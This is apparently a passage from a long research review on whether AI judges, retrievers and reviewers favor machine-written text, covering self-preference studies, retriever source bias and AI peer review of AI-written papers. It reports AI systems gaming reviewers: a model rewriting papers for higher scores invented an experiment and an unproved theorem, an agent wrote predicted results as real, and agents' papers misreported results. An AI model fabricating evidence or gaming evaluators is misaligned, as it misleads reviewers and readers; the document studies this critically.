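The drop for GPT-4o and Qwen suggests that extra facts explained a good part of their original preference. But with a bias of 49%, GPT-4o still chose its revision about three times out of four. Some of this preference may be deserved, because many applicants aren't practiced writers and a revision that fixes awkward English is an improvement. Yu's objection is more persuasive here than for scientific abstracts.

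The researchers also had 18 people judge pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently picked their own summary even where people thought the human one was better. This is the study's most direct evidence that the models' preference goes beyond quality, but it rests on little data. Each person judged 30 pairs, three people judged each pair, and only the pairs where people preferred the human summary count here.

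The main test by Xu and colleagues can't distinguish self-preference, their name for the effect, from source bias, because the machine summary was always the judge's own. Their comparisons between models suggest that most of the effect is source bias. After the quality controls, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over Llama's by 15.5. Llama was close to neutral, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When the researchers used human verdicts as the measure of quality, no model had a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's.

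In the test with revised summaries, GPT-4o shared most of Llama's apparent preference for its own writing. Llama favored its own revisions over GPT-4o's by 33 points, and GPT-4o also favored Llama's revisions over its own, by 25 points.

To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated a shortlist. In each run, they gave a model a human and a machine summary for each of five candidates and had it choose four of the ten. A neutral model would choose two of each kind on average. Over 30 runs for each of 24 occupations, the machine summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest effects in fields such as sales and accounting. If the 60% is a relative increase, machine summaries took about 2.5 of the four places. If it is a difference in percentage points, like the paper's other bias figures, they took about 3.5. The simulation has the same weakness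 as the main test, because it used the summaries that could contain extra facts.

Telling the judge to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text reduced the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek. Adding the two smallest Llama models as judges and taking a majority vote reduced it to between 23% and 30% for all three. However, those two models had almost no preference, so their votes may have been close to random, and random votes would weaken a justified preference just as much as a bias. For example, if GPT-4o picks the machine summary 91% of the time and the other two votes are random, the majority picks it about 70% of the time, and the bias falls from 82% to 41%.

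### How a search system ranks text

A model that writes a paper also has to find earlier work, and it usually relies on a search system to do so. A paper that the system ranks tenth has little chance of a citation if the model reads only the top five. Many search systems use a neural retriever, a small language model that ranks passages in four steps:

1. The retriever turns each passage in the collection into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its content.
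2. When a query arrives, the retriever turns it into an embedding of the same length.
3. It multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products. The total is the passage's score.
4. It sorts the passages by score and returns the highest.

If each list has only two numbers, a query of (1, 2) gives a passage of (3, 1) a score of (1 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 5 and a passage of (1, 3) a score of (1 × 1) + (2 × 3) = 7, so the second passage ranks higher. The retriever learns from examples which numbers to assign. For each example query, training raises the score of a passage that people marked as relevant and lowers the scores of others.

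The retriever doesn't rate quality, so a preference for machine text would have to come from the embeddings. In 2024, Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported such a preference and named it source bias. They had Meta's Llama 2 rewrite every passage in two collections while keeping the meaning, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. The collections were SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts, and NQ320K, which pairs questions with Wikipedia passages.

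Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the finding. One retriever, ANCE, ranked the machine version of a correct SciFact abstract first for 24.7% of queries and the human version first for 15.3%. The other three retrievers in that comparison also favored the machine versions. However, the four had all learned from MS MARCO, a large collection of web search queries, so the bias could have come from the training data rather than from neural retrieval itself.

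### Which training produces the bias

To separate the two, Xion and Nejdl took retrievers that had not yet been trained on labeled queries and trained copies of them on different data. The results are clearest for a retriever called Contriever. The table shows how often its top result was the human version of the correct passage and how often it was the machine version.

| Training data | SciFact, human | SciFact, machine | NQ320K, human | NQ320K, machine |
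|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labeled queries | 27.7% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| The same collection, human text | 26.0% | 30.7% | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| The same collection, Llama 2 text | 20.0% | 36.0% | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Contriever preferred human text before any labeled training. After training on MS MARCO, it preferred machine text, and after training on machine-written passages, its preference for machine text was even stronger. Training on the human version of NQ320K led Contriever and the three other retrievers in the study to favor human text. Training on the human version of SciFact had no consistent effect across the four.

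The NQ320K result may not apply to other collections. The training and test queries draw on the same set of passages, so a retriever could have learned the wording of particular human passages rather than a general preference for human writing. A retriever trained on the Llama 2 version could likewise have learned the wording of particular Llama 2 passages.

The effect of training on MS MARCO was less consistent than Xion and Nejdl describe. After this training, the retrievers favored machine text in seven of eight tests, but in three of the eight they had favored it more strongly before. The two AugTriever retrievers also became much worse at search. On SciFact, they ranked the correct human abstract first for more than a fifth of queries before the training and for 3% after it, so their later preferences are weak evidence about working search systems.

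Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections, again with a machine rewrite of each human passage. They measured the share of machine text in the top five results, giving more weight to higher positions. The five retrievers trained mainly on labeled search data, such as MS MARCO, favored machine text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection. The others showed no consistent preference.

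Several of the collections contain scientific papers, and the size of the bias varied between them. An unbiased retriever would give machine text 50% of the weighted top five. For the five retrievers trained on labeled search data, machine text's share was 51% to 53% on SciFact, 52% to 54% on SCIDOCS and 57% to 67% on TREC-COVID, which covers coronavirus research. For general-purpose retrievers, its share on SCIDOCS ranged from 24% to 53%. A literature search tool could therefore favor machine text slightly or human text strongly, depending on its retriever.

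Huang and colleagues also trained three of the neutral or human-leaning retrievers on MS MARCO. On SCIDOCS, all three favored human text before this training and machine text after it. The researchers attribute the change to how people label search data. In MS MARCO, the passages people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest and to use slightly more specific words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to use these features as a shortcut to relevance will therefore score machine text higher, even if it never saw any during training.

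A further experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this account. In training, a retriever compares each relevant passage with others that it should score lower. They trained one version in which those other passages were relevant to different queries, so that all the passages compared were similar in style. Its average preference for machine text was 0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.097 under the standard method, but it was also less accurate at finding relevant passages.

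The other experiment changed the embeddings after training. The researchers averaged the difference between the embeddings of machine and human versions of about 1,100 passages, which gave them a direction that corresponds to machine style. They then removed the part of every passage's embedding that lay along that direction:

new embedding = v − (v · n) n

Here v is the old embedding, n is the style direction scaled to length 1, and v · n is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If v is (3, 4) and n is (1, 0), the new embedding is (0, 4). On average over five collections, this change reduced one retriever's bias to a tenth of its original size and the other four retrievers' biases to between half and two-thirds. Passages written by a newer model, Qwen3 32B, gave similar results in most cases.

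Training on labeled queries isn't enough by itself to produce the bias, since training on the human version of NQ320K, which is also labeled, pushed retrievers in the opposite direction. The bias seems to depend on how the relevant passages in the training data differ from the rest. Huang and colleagues call the training a plausible contributor but not the only cause.

### Why perplexity doesn't explain it

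Earlier research attributed source bias to perplexity, because machine text is more predictable than human text and retrievers are built from language models. Low perplexity seems to explain part of LLM judges' preference for text from their own model family, but it predicts retrievers' rankings poorly.

Xion and Nejdl measured how predictable each passage was to the retriever itself (its perplexity) by reattaching the component that lets a language model predict words. They then checked whether the more predictable of two versions also got the higher score. If perplexity drove the ranking, the more predictable version should score higher well over half the time. It did so 42.2% of the time for Contriever on SciFact, and 46.1% after training on MS MARCO. The method is imperfect because training had changed the rest of the retriever, and the reattached component may no longer work well with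 it.

Huang and colleagues reached a similar result without that component. They measured the perplexity of passages with Llama 3 and compared it with the retrievers' scores for 57.6 million query-passage pairs. More predictable passages scored higher, but the correlations were only between −0.021 and −0.033, so perplexity explained at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. A low correlation is unsurprising, because most of that variation comes from whether a passage is on topic. Still, low perplexity is typical of both machine text and passages marked as relevant. The retrievers probably rely on other features that correlate with low perplexity, which nobody has identified yet.

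The researchers could rule out length as one possible explanation. The machine rewrites were often shorter than the originals, but retrievers trained on labeled data still ranked the rewrites higher when the researchers made them longer.

### Literature search and citation by AI writers

No published study appears to have tested whether an AI system that writes papers is more likely to find or cite machine-written ones, so extending the results on general search to scientific citation is an inference. The closest evidence is the literature-review test by Laurito and colleagues, in which models had to choose between two abstracts of the same paper. In practice, a writer chooses among different papers, can cite many of them, and may read more than the abstract.

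Several studies examine how models choose sources, but they don't vary whether a human or a model wrote the text. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 search agents, which are models that look things up and act on the results. The agents favored items from certain sources even when the alternatives met the same requirements, and controlled experiments confirmed that the source's identity affected the choice. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) keeps a paper's content fixed and varies signals such as the journal's prestige, the citation count and the authors' institutions. The same design could test source bias by varying whether a human or a model wrote the abstract.

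There is also reason to think that a bias in search would be weaker in citations, because models can cite papers from memory without retrieving them. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared citations by models and by people in the same passages and found that models cite earlier work more favorably. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed this, which fits other evidence that models rely on memory even when they can search.

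*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarizes experiments in which models produced reference lists from memory and strongly favored papers that were already highly cited, were more recent, had shorter titles and came from prestigious venues. Citations take years to accumulate, so a preference for highly cited papers currently favors work from before language models were common. The preference for recent papers has the opposite effect, and its effect on machine-written work will grow as such work makes up more of the literature.

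How a model treats search results may also depend on the task. Żatuchin describes a 2025 study by Y.-S. Chen and colleagues in which models favored their own text when the prompt asked about style, but not when they had to answer factual questions from the passages. A model looking for a specific result to cite may behave more as the models did with factual questions. The writing could influence a model more when it picks papers for a general overview, as in the abstract experiment.

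## Experiments with AI-written and AI-rewritten papers

In the experiments on products, abstracts and résumés, models chose between two short texts, whereas a conference reviewer reads and scores a whole paper. Researchers have come closer to conference review by having AI reviewers score complete papers written by models and by people, or the same paper before and after a model rewrote it.

### A simulated conference

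Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in *LLM-REVal* and have since updated the study with reviewers from 2026. They sampled 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics such as reasoning, code generation and continual learning. For each one, a research agent (a program that uses language models to carry out a research project) wrote a competing paper from the original's keywords. The agent searched the literature, chose an idea, planned experiments and drafted the text in ICLR's format. DeepSeek-R1 generated the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text.

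Three other models then reviewed all 200 papers. For each paper, each model wrote three reviews, author replies, three updated reviews and a senior reviewer's summary. The paper's score is the average of the seven ratings on a ten-point scale, and a paper that averages 6 or more counts as accepted.

| Reviewer | Score, human papers | Score, AI papers | Gap | Pairs won by human / AI paper | Accepted, human / AI papers |
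|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | +0.33 | 19% / 47% | 47% / 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | +0.17 | 19% / 42% | 49% / 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | +0.14 | 29% / 43% | 47% / 71% |

All three reviewers favored the AI papers, but the acceptance rates are the least reliable measure of how strongly. Gemini accepted 71% of the AI papers even though their average rating was below 6, so many must have scored at or just above the threshold and the rest well below it. Because the ratings were so close together, a slightly different threshold could have produced a very different gap in acceptance rates.

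No reviewer scored its own papers, so the experiment doesn't test self-preference. DeepSeek made both author models and one of the reviewers, which allows a rough check for family preference. That reviewer's gap of 0.17 points lies between the other two reviewers' gaps, so family preference doesn't explain the result, and if the gap is a bias, it is a source bias.

### Whether the AI papers deserved their scores

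Li and colleagues had first tested the reviewers on 100 other ICLR submissions, half of them accepted. The reviewers' verdicts matched the real decisions for 66% to 80% of the papers. But humans wrote all of these papers, so the test couldn't show whether the reviewers favored AI-written ones.

The researchers therefore asked 13 people with graduate-level training in computer science to compare 15 of the human-AI pairs without knowing who had written which paper. Two people judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), and called the other 3 ties. Ignoring ties, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if each vote were a coin toss.

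The bigger problem is that the researchers chose the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in the AI paper's favor, about 0.8 points on average, and extreme gaps partly reflect chance. Suppose an unbiased reviewer gives noisy scores, and the gaps between equally good papers average zero with a standard deviation of half a point. The 15 largest of 100 such gaps would still average about 0.8 points. People who read those 15 pairs would choose the human paper about half the time, which would seem to contradict the reviewer even though it was unbiased.

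However, chance doesn't explain why the annotators leaned toward the human papers. If the AI reviewers' scores contain any information about quality, the AI papers should compare best with the human ones in these pairs. The lean may be real, but it is based on few votes. A random sample of pairs would have shown how large the typical disagreement is.

To hide authorship, the researchers also removed the figures, appendices and references from the papers the annotators read, which may have hurt the human-written papers more. Three of the 13 annotators had helped write the study, and only seven had reviewed papers before. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was moderate (about 0.52).

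Another limit is that the research agent ran no experiments, but predicted the results and wrote them up as if they were real. The researchers capped each predicted improvement at the size reported in the matched human paper, so the AI papers could not win by claiming larger gains. Predicted results could still be tidier than real ones, which often include a benchmark where the method fails. A reviewer who knew the numbers were made up would reject all 100 papers, but a human reviewer who saw only the manuscript might be fooled too. Part of the AI papers' score may therefore reflect undetected fabrication rather than a preference for machine writing.

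The two papers in each pair also presented different ideas, though they shared a topic. The research agent tended to propose ideas with a positive message, while some of the human papers documented failures, risks or unfairness in existing models. Li and colleagues found that the AI reviewers scored such critical papers 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers about new methods that ICLR's human reviewers had scored the same. If a fifth of the human papers were critical and none of the AI papers were, this penalty, which doesn't apply to human papers about new methods, would account for 0.06 to 0.10 points of the gap.

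### Rewriting a paper without new experiments

Starting from a human paper and changing only the text avoids most of these problems. Baumann and colleagues took 60 random ICLR 2026 submissions and had AI reviewers score them. They then gave a GPT model each paper's source file and an AI review of it, and told it to rewrite the paper for a higher score. The model ran no experiments, and nobody edited its output before the second review. The researchers call this "paper laundering". Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

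GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the papers under four sets of instructions, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed them. Averaged over all 24 combinations, scores rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. This increase is larger than any of the score gaps between AI and human papers in *LLM-REVal*. The two studies used different reviewers and instructions, but the comparison suggests that rewording alone could produce such a gap, whether a human or an AI did the research.

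Most of the changes were stylistic. In the average paper, the model added 52 hedging words such as "may" and removed 29, and it added 34 emphatic words such as "robust" and removed 23. But the model sometimes changed the science too. The researchers read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, and found that the model had added an invented experiment with accuracy figures to one and a new theorem without a proof to another. Such additions may explain some of the largest increases, so the 0.45 points can't all be attributed to style.

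The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores for the rewritten papers more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues consider this consistent with self-preference, but since only GPT models did the rewriting, the GPT reviewers may simply react more strongly to any rewrite. Having Claude rewrite the same papers would test this. If the GPT reviewers still raised their scores more than Claude did, self-preference would not be needed to explain the difference.

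*LLM-REVal* also includes a test in which a model only polished human papers, paragraph by paragraph, while keeping their content, including the reported results. After the model had polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, which is higher than the average any of the three reviewers gave the AI papers. The polished papers also became more like the AI papers in several measures of style, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

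Across the study's papers, scores correlated positively with vocabulary variety (0.28) and negatively with length (−0.19). These correlations are weak evidence that reviewers reward varied vocabulary or brevity. The AI papers were shorter, had more varied vocabulary and scored higher, so the same pattern would appear if the reviewers liked them for some other reason.

### Whether clearer writing deserves a higher score

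Some of the increase may be fair. A paper that is easier to follow is more useful to its readers, so a reviewer who scores it higher for that reason isn't biased. Conferences usually ask reviewers to consider clarity as well as soundness and originality, and Baumann and colleagues gave their AI reviewers the same criteria. People also liked GPT-4's versions in the experiment with abstracts.

Baumann and colleagues accept that a model can make a paper more readable, but they object that these rewrites served the AI reviewer's preferences and added no evidence, and that no author had checked them. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) similarly treats an AI score for a revised passage as a judgment of that passage, not as evidence that its claims are better supported.

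Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording only a paper's abstract can raise AI reviewers' scores for soundness and significance, although the science is the same. Clearer prose should raise a paper's clarity score but have little effect on its soundness score, so one way to test whether an increase is fair is to check which scores rise.

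It also helps to check whether a revision fixed the problems the reviewer raised. In *LLM-REVal*, the research agent revised low-scoring papers using the AI reviews. The average score rose by 0.26 to 0.30 points for human papers and by 0.27 to 0.43 for AI papers. Some of this increase is due to chance, because the researchers selected papers with low first scores, which would probably have scored higher in a second review even without changes.

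For 22 of the revised papers, the researchers looked at 230 complaints that appeared in the first reviews but not in the second. Of these, 56 could not be fixed by rewriting, such as requests for new baselines. Annotators judged that the revision had dealt with 81 of the other 174, or 47%. Li and colleagues take this as support for the higher scores. But about two-thirds of the 230 complaints disappeared without a fix. Either the AI reviewers raise different complaints each time they read a paper, or the new wording made them overlook remaining problems, and neither would justify a higher score.

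A revision can earn a higher score by improving the research. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, built a system that changes a paper's code, runs new experiments and updates the text. They applied it to 30 ICLR papers (25 rejected and five borderline) for five rounds each. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was carried out, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. An AI reviewer that scores such a paper higher is responding at least partly to new evidence, which a rewrite alone can't provide.

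The study's main scores come from the same AI reviewer that guided the revisions, so they may partly measure how well the revisions matched that reviewer's preferences. To check this, Vats and colleagues had a separate system, Stanford Reviewer, score every version of the papers whose first revision had followed the original human reviews. It also gave later versions higher scores. But this check would not detect a preference that both AI reviewers share, and no human reviewers scored the revised papers.

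### Models that edit their own work

A model that writes a paper can also act as its own reviewer and decide when a draft is good enough. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early study, showed how this can go wrong. Six models of the time, including GPT-4 and Gemini, translated sentences into English from languages such as Yoruba. Each model listed the errors in its translation, rewrote it, and kept the new version only if it gave that version a better score. Each model went through these steps ten times. Scores ran from −25 to 0, where 0 means no errors.

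To check the models' scores, a graduate student rated 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before and after the ten rounds. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end, and Gemini overrated its own by 9.6 and 17.6. The student found no measurable improvement in quality, although the text had become more fluent by an automatic measure. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about 4-month-old mice that used to have diabetes as one about four rats that had developed it. After two revisions the mistake was still there, but GPT-4 now gave the sentence a perfect score.

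The growing gap could arise without favoritism. A model that keeps a draft only when its own score goes up will tend to keep the drafts it happened to overrate. Another of the study's experiments fits this explanation. Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation of its own by 8.8 points, but when it picked the best of 32, it overrated the winner by 20.9. The highest of many noisy scores will tend to be too high even if the judge has no preference for its own work. The same thing can happen when a research agent writes many drafts and submits the one it rates highest.

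A paraphrasing test by Xu and colleagues is better evidence that models favor a familiar style, because it didn't involve selecting the best output. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini reworded translations by an unrelated system. The quality fell, but the models rated their rewordings as improvements.

The models' translations improved when a program that could see a correct translation pointed out their errors. An unfinished paper has no correct version to check against, but an outside reviewer may still be better than none. In *AppliedScientist*, papers improved more when the system received a new AI review in each round than when it followed the same self-review instructions every time. However, the scores for that comparison came only from the reviewer that also gave the feedback, because Vats and colleagues didn't have Stanford Reviewer score the self-revised papers.

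### Research agents that judge their own ideas

A research agent has to decide which of its ideas to pursue before it writes anything, and experimental results can be used to check its judgment of those ideas. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 propose changes to machine-learning programs for eight tasks. They ran the changes and asked five models, including those three, to predict each result. The final set contained 269 usable ideas.

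To correct for each model's general optimism, the researchers measured how far each prediction exceeded what that model typically predicted for a change of that size. To cancel out the idea's quality, they then subtracted the same figure for the other four models' predictions about the same idea.

Models were more optimistic about their own ideas by only 0.01 standard deviations of the results on a task (95% interval −0.06 to +0.08). This is one of the strongest negative results on self-preference, because the models were recent and the reference labels didn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the models had intended half of their ideas to make the program worse, and they were predicting a number. They might still favor their own ideas when rating novelty or importance, which no experiment can measure directly.

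Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-SEARCH*, found that AI judges slightly preferred answers by models from their own families in a task that does depend on judgment. Models had to work out the central idea of a published paper by asking yes-or-no questions, and three AI judges scored their guesses out of ten for how well they matched the real idea. The judges rated guesses by models from their own families 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, partly because one judge gave higher scores to all the models.

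In another part of the study, four models each proposed the next question, and one of them chose which to ask. Every model favored its own questions and GPT-5.4's. For example, GPT-OSS-120B chose its own 30% of the time and GPT-5.4's 34%, when an even split would give each model 25%. Choosing its own question isn't necessarily a mistake, since that question may better suit the model's line of thought. The preference did little harm, since final scores were between 5.19 and 5.34 whichever model chose.

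### Research agents that review their own papers

Some systems both write papers and review them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers, and the Automated Reviewer its makers built to score them. By that reviewer's scores, the papers approach the standard of a conference workshop, which is easier to get into than the main conference. The makers found that the reviewer agrees with human decisions on ICLR papers about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. As in *LLM-REVal*, however, agreement on ordinary conference submissions doesn't show that the reviewer is fair to papers written entirely by a model.

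*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested self-review more directly. Three research agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5), wrote 39 papers each. Every agent then reviewed all 117 papers, including its own. The agents differed in how strict they were, but they didn't favor their own papers.

The result may depend on the agents' access to the code and logs behind each paper. They could check the reported numbers, which leaves less room for favoritism than judging the text alone. The reported results didn't match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's.

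Stanford Reviewer, which was given only the manuscripts, scored Claude Code's papers 5.45 on average, close to its estimated average of 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR 2025. Yet the researchers judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. The similar averages don't show that Stanford Reviewer preferred AI papers. Zhang and colleagues classed each of its reviews as favorable or not, and found that it favored 41% of Claude Code's papers and 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected. Its scores also barely distinguished accepted human papers from rejected ones, with a gap of 0.25 points compared with 1.52 for human reviewers.

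The agents that could see the code scored the papers lower than Stanford Reviewer had, by 0.42 points for Codex and about 0.85 for the other two. Part of that drop may have occurred because the agents are stricter reviewers, and not because they saw the code. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to have the same agents score the papers without the code.

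## What conference records show about AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers

In the experiments on whole papers, AI systems wrote the reviews and set the scores. At a real conference, a person usually submits the review and can change the model's rating or ignore it. ICLR publishes the reviews and ratings of both accepted and rejected papers, so researchers can check whether reviewers who used AI gave higher ratings to papers whose authors had also used it. But AI use wasn't assigned at random, and researchers have to infer it from the text because authors and reviewers often don't disclose it.

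*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) is the most thorough study of how AI-assisted reviews treat AI-assisted papers. Its dataset has over 125,000 pairs, each a paper and one of its reviews, from ICLR and NeurIPS (2024 and 2025) and ICML (2025). The main analysis uses 74,414 pairs from ICLR, because few rejected papers from NeurIPS and ICML are public.

### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

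Models use some words, such as "delve" and "bolster", more often than people do. Weixin Liang and colleagues had used this difference to estimate how much AI text whole conferences contained, and Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to individual papers and reviews. It starts from two lists of word frequencies. One comes from computer science abstracts published before November 2023, and the other from a model's paraphrases of those abstracts. For each sentence in a new text, the lists give a probability P that a human would write it and a probability Q that a model would. The estimated share of AI text, α, is the value that maximizes

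log-likelihood = sum over all sentences of log[(1 − α) × P + α × Q]

Suppose a text has ten sentences, of which two could only have come from a model and eight only from a human. If α is the share of sentences written by a model, the likelihood is proportional to α² × (1 − α)⁸, which is highest at α = 0.2. Real sentences are much less clear-cut, so the estimate for a single text is noisy.

Sharma and colleagues called a text AI-assisted if α was above 0.15, and human otherwise. The "human" group therefore includes text lightly edited with AI and any AI-assisted text that the method missed. By this standard, 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted.

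### The apparent favoritism

The table shows the average ratings at ICLR, on a ten-point scale.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted papers got lower ratings whether or not the reviewer used AI, and both kinds of paper got higher ratings in AI-assisted reviews. These differences could arise without favoritism, because AI-assisted papers may be worse and reviewers who use AI may be more lenient. Favoritism would appear as an interaction effect, with AI-assisted reviews raising the ratings of AI-assisted papers more than those of human papers. Here, the increase was 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.25 points for human papers, so the interaction effect is 0.38 points.

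Some research areas might have both more AI use and different ratings, so the researchers also fitted a regression that adjusts for area:

rating = baseline + a × (AI-assisted paper) + b × (AI-assisted review) + c × (both) + area + error

Each term in parentheses is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The estimates were −0.96 for a, +0.25 for b and +0.376 for c, the interaction effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.53). Adjusting for area therefore made almost no difference.

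### Comparing reviews of the same paper

The regression still compares different papers. If AI-assisted reviews happened to go to the better AI-assisted papers, they would look more lenient toward those papers than they were. Sharma and colleagues therefore subtracted the average human rating from the average AI-assisted rating for each of the 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind. The average difference was 0.340 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.244 for human-written papers, so the interaction effect fell to 0.096.

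The p-value was 0.058 in a one-tailed test, which checks only for a bias in favor of AI-assisted papers. A two-tailed test, which also checks for a bias against them, would have given about 0.12.

Almost all of the drop comes from the AI-assisted papers. Their gain from an AI-assisted review fell from 0.629 to 0.340 points, while the gain for human papers hardly changed (0.253 to 0.244). The AI-assisted papers with only human reviews were probably weaker than the other AI-assisted papers, which would have lowered the average human rating in the first comparison.

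### How rating compression can look like favoritism

Even comparing AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper can show favoritism where there is none, if AI-assisted reviews use a narrower range of ratings. Human reviewers gave human papers 5.12 on average and AI-assisted papers 4.15. Suppose an AI reviewer gives every paper a 6.5. Its ratings are then 1.38 points higher than the human reviewers' for human papers and 2.35 points higher for AI-assisted ones. It appears to favor AI-assisted papers by 0.97 points, although its ratings don't depend on who wrote the paper.

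Milder compression has a smaller effect. If a reviewer's rating rises by s points whenever the human rating rises by one point, then

apparent favoritism = (1 − s) × gap in human ratings between the two groups

The reviewer who always gives 6.5 has an s of 0. We can estimate s for AI-assisted reviews from the ICLR figures for human papers. The average human rating was 5.12 for all papers and 6.47 for accepted ones. The average AI-assisted rating rose less, from 5.37 to 6.41. That makes s about 0.77 points for every point in the human ratings, which implies an apparent favoritism of (1 − 0.77) × 0.97, or 0.22 points. The estimate is crude, because these same ratings helped decide which papers were accepted. But 0.22 is more than the 0.096 points left in the same-paper comparison, so compression could account for all of that remainder.

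Sharma and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They set aside one human review of each paper and used its rating to measure the paper's quality. When that rating was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews rated the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than its other human reviews did. The difference disappeared for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of this lowest group but 2.2% of the group rated 8 or higher, so they benefited most from this leniency.

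### Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o

An AI-assisted review reflects both the model and the person using it. To isolate the model's effect, the researchers had GPT-4o review papers from the 2025 conferences, following each conference's guidelines. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews. The table shows how much higher GPT-4o's ratings were than the human reviewers' ratings.

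| Papers | AI-assisted papers | Human papers | Interaction effect | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, all | +2.25 | +1.62 | +0.625 | 0.002 |
| ICLR, accepted | +0.67 | +0.71 | −0.038 | 0.57 |
| NeurIPS, mostly accepted (six-point scale) | +0.41 | +0.38 | +0.025 | 0.36 |
| ICML, mostly accepted (five-point scale) | +0.77 | +0.76 | +0.015 | 0.33 |

GPT-4o almost always gave ICLR papers a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality, so it scores much like a reviewer who always gives 6.5. In the regression for ICLR 2025, human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers 0.90 points below human-written ones. If the sampled papers had the same gap, GPT-4o rated the AI-assisted papers about 0.28 points below the human-written ones. The +0.625 would then arise because human reviewers marked the AI-assisted papers down by more than GPT-4o did.

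The word lists come from the output of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so many of the AI-assisted papers were probably written with OpenAI's models. This is therefore also a rough test of self-preference or family preference. GPT-4o showed neither among accepted papers.

### How strong the null result is

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the apparent favoritism comes from general leniency toward weak papers. They tested this by repeating the same-paper comparison separately for papers of different quality, again using the rating from the review they had set aside.

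| Rating in the review set aside | AI-assisted papers | Human papers | Interaction effect | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | 2,595 | +0.038 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | +0.082 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | −0.090 | 0.52 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | 1,287 | +0.369 | 0.14 |

None of these effects is significant, but the groups of AI-assisted papers are small. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) found that first-round ratings of the same ICLR 2025 paper had a variance of about 2.05. If a paper has one AI-assisted review and two human ones, the difference between the AI-assisted rating and the average human rating then has a standard deviation of √(2.05 × 1.5), or about 1.75 points. The 95% margin of error for the average difference is therefore about 0.6 points for 29 papers, 0.4 for 65 and 0.26 for 173. The test could easily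 miss a preference as large as the original 0.376 in three of the four groups.

The average effect across the groups, weighted by the number of AI-assisted papers in each, is +0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.19. The results are therefore consistent with no preference, but also with a preference of nearly a quarter of a point.

One review is also a poor measure of quality. Arbuzov and colleagues report that two ratings of the same ICLR 2025 paper had a correlation of 0.15 before the reviewers' discussion and 0.33 after it. With a correlation of 0.33, sorting papers by a single rating removes only about a third of the quality gap between the two groups, so the AI-assisted papers in each row are still weaker on average. Compression would make the remaining gap look like favoritism, so this problem doesn't explain the null result and makes it more striking.

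The regressions within the same quality groups don't fit the authors' account. Compression should have its largest effect among the weakest papers, where AI-assisted reviews are most lenient. But the interaction effect was about 0.1 points for those papers, compared with about 0.5 points (statistically significant) for papers rated 5 or 6. The same-paper comparison is more reliable because it doesn't mix different papers, but nobody has explained why the two methods disagree about the middle group.

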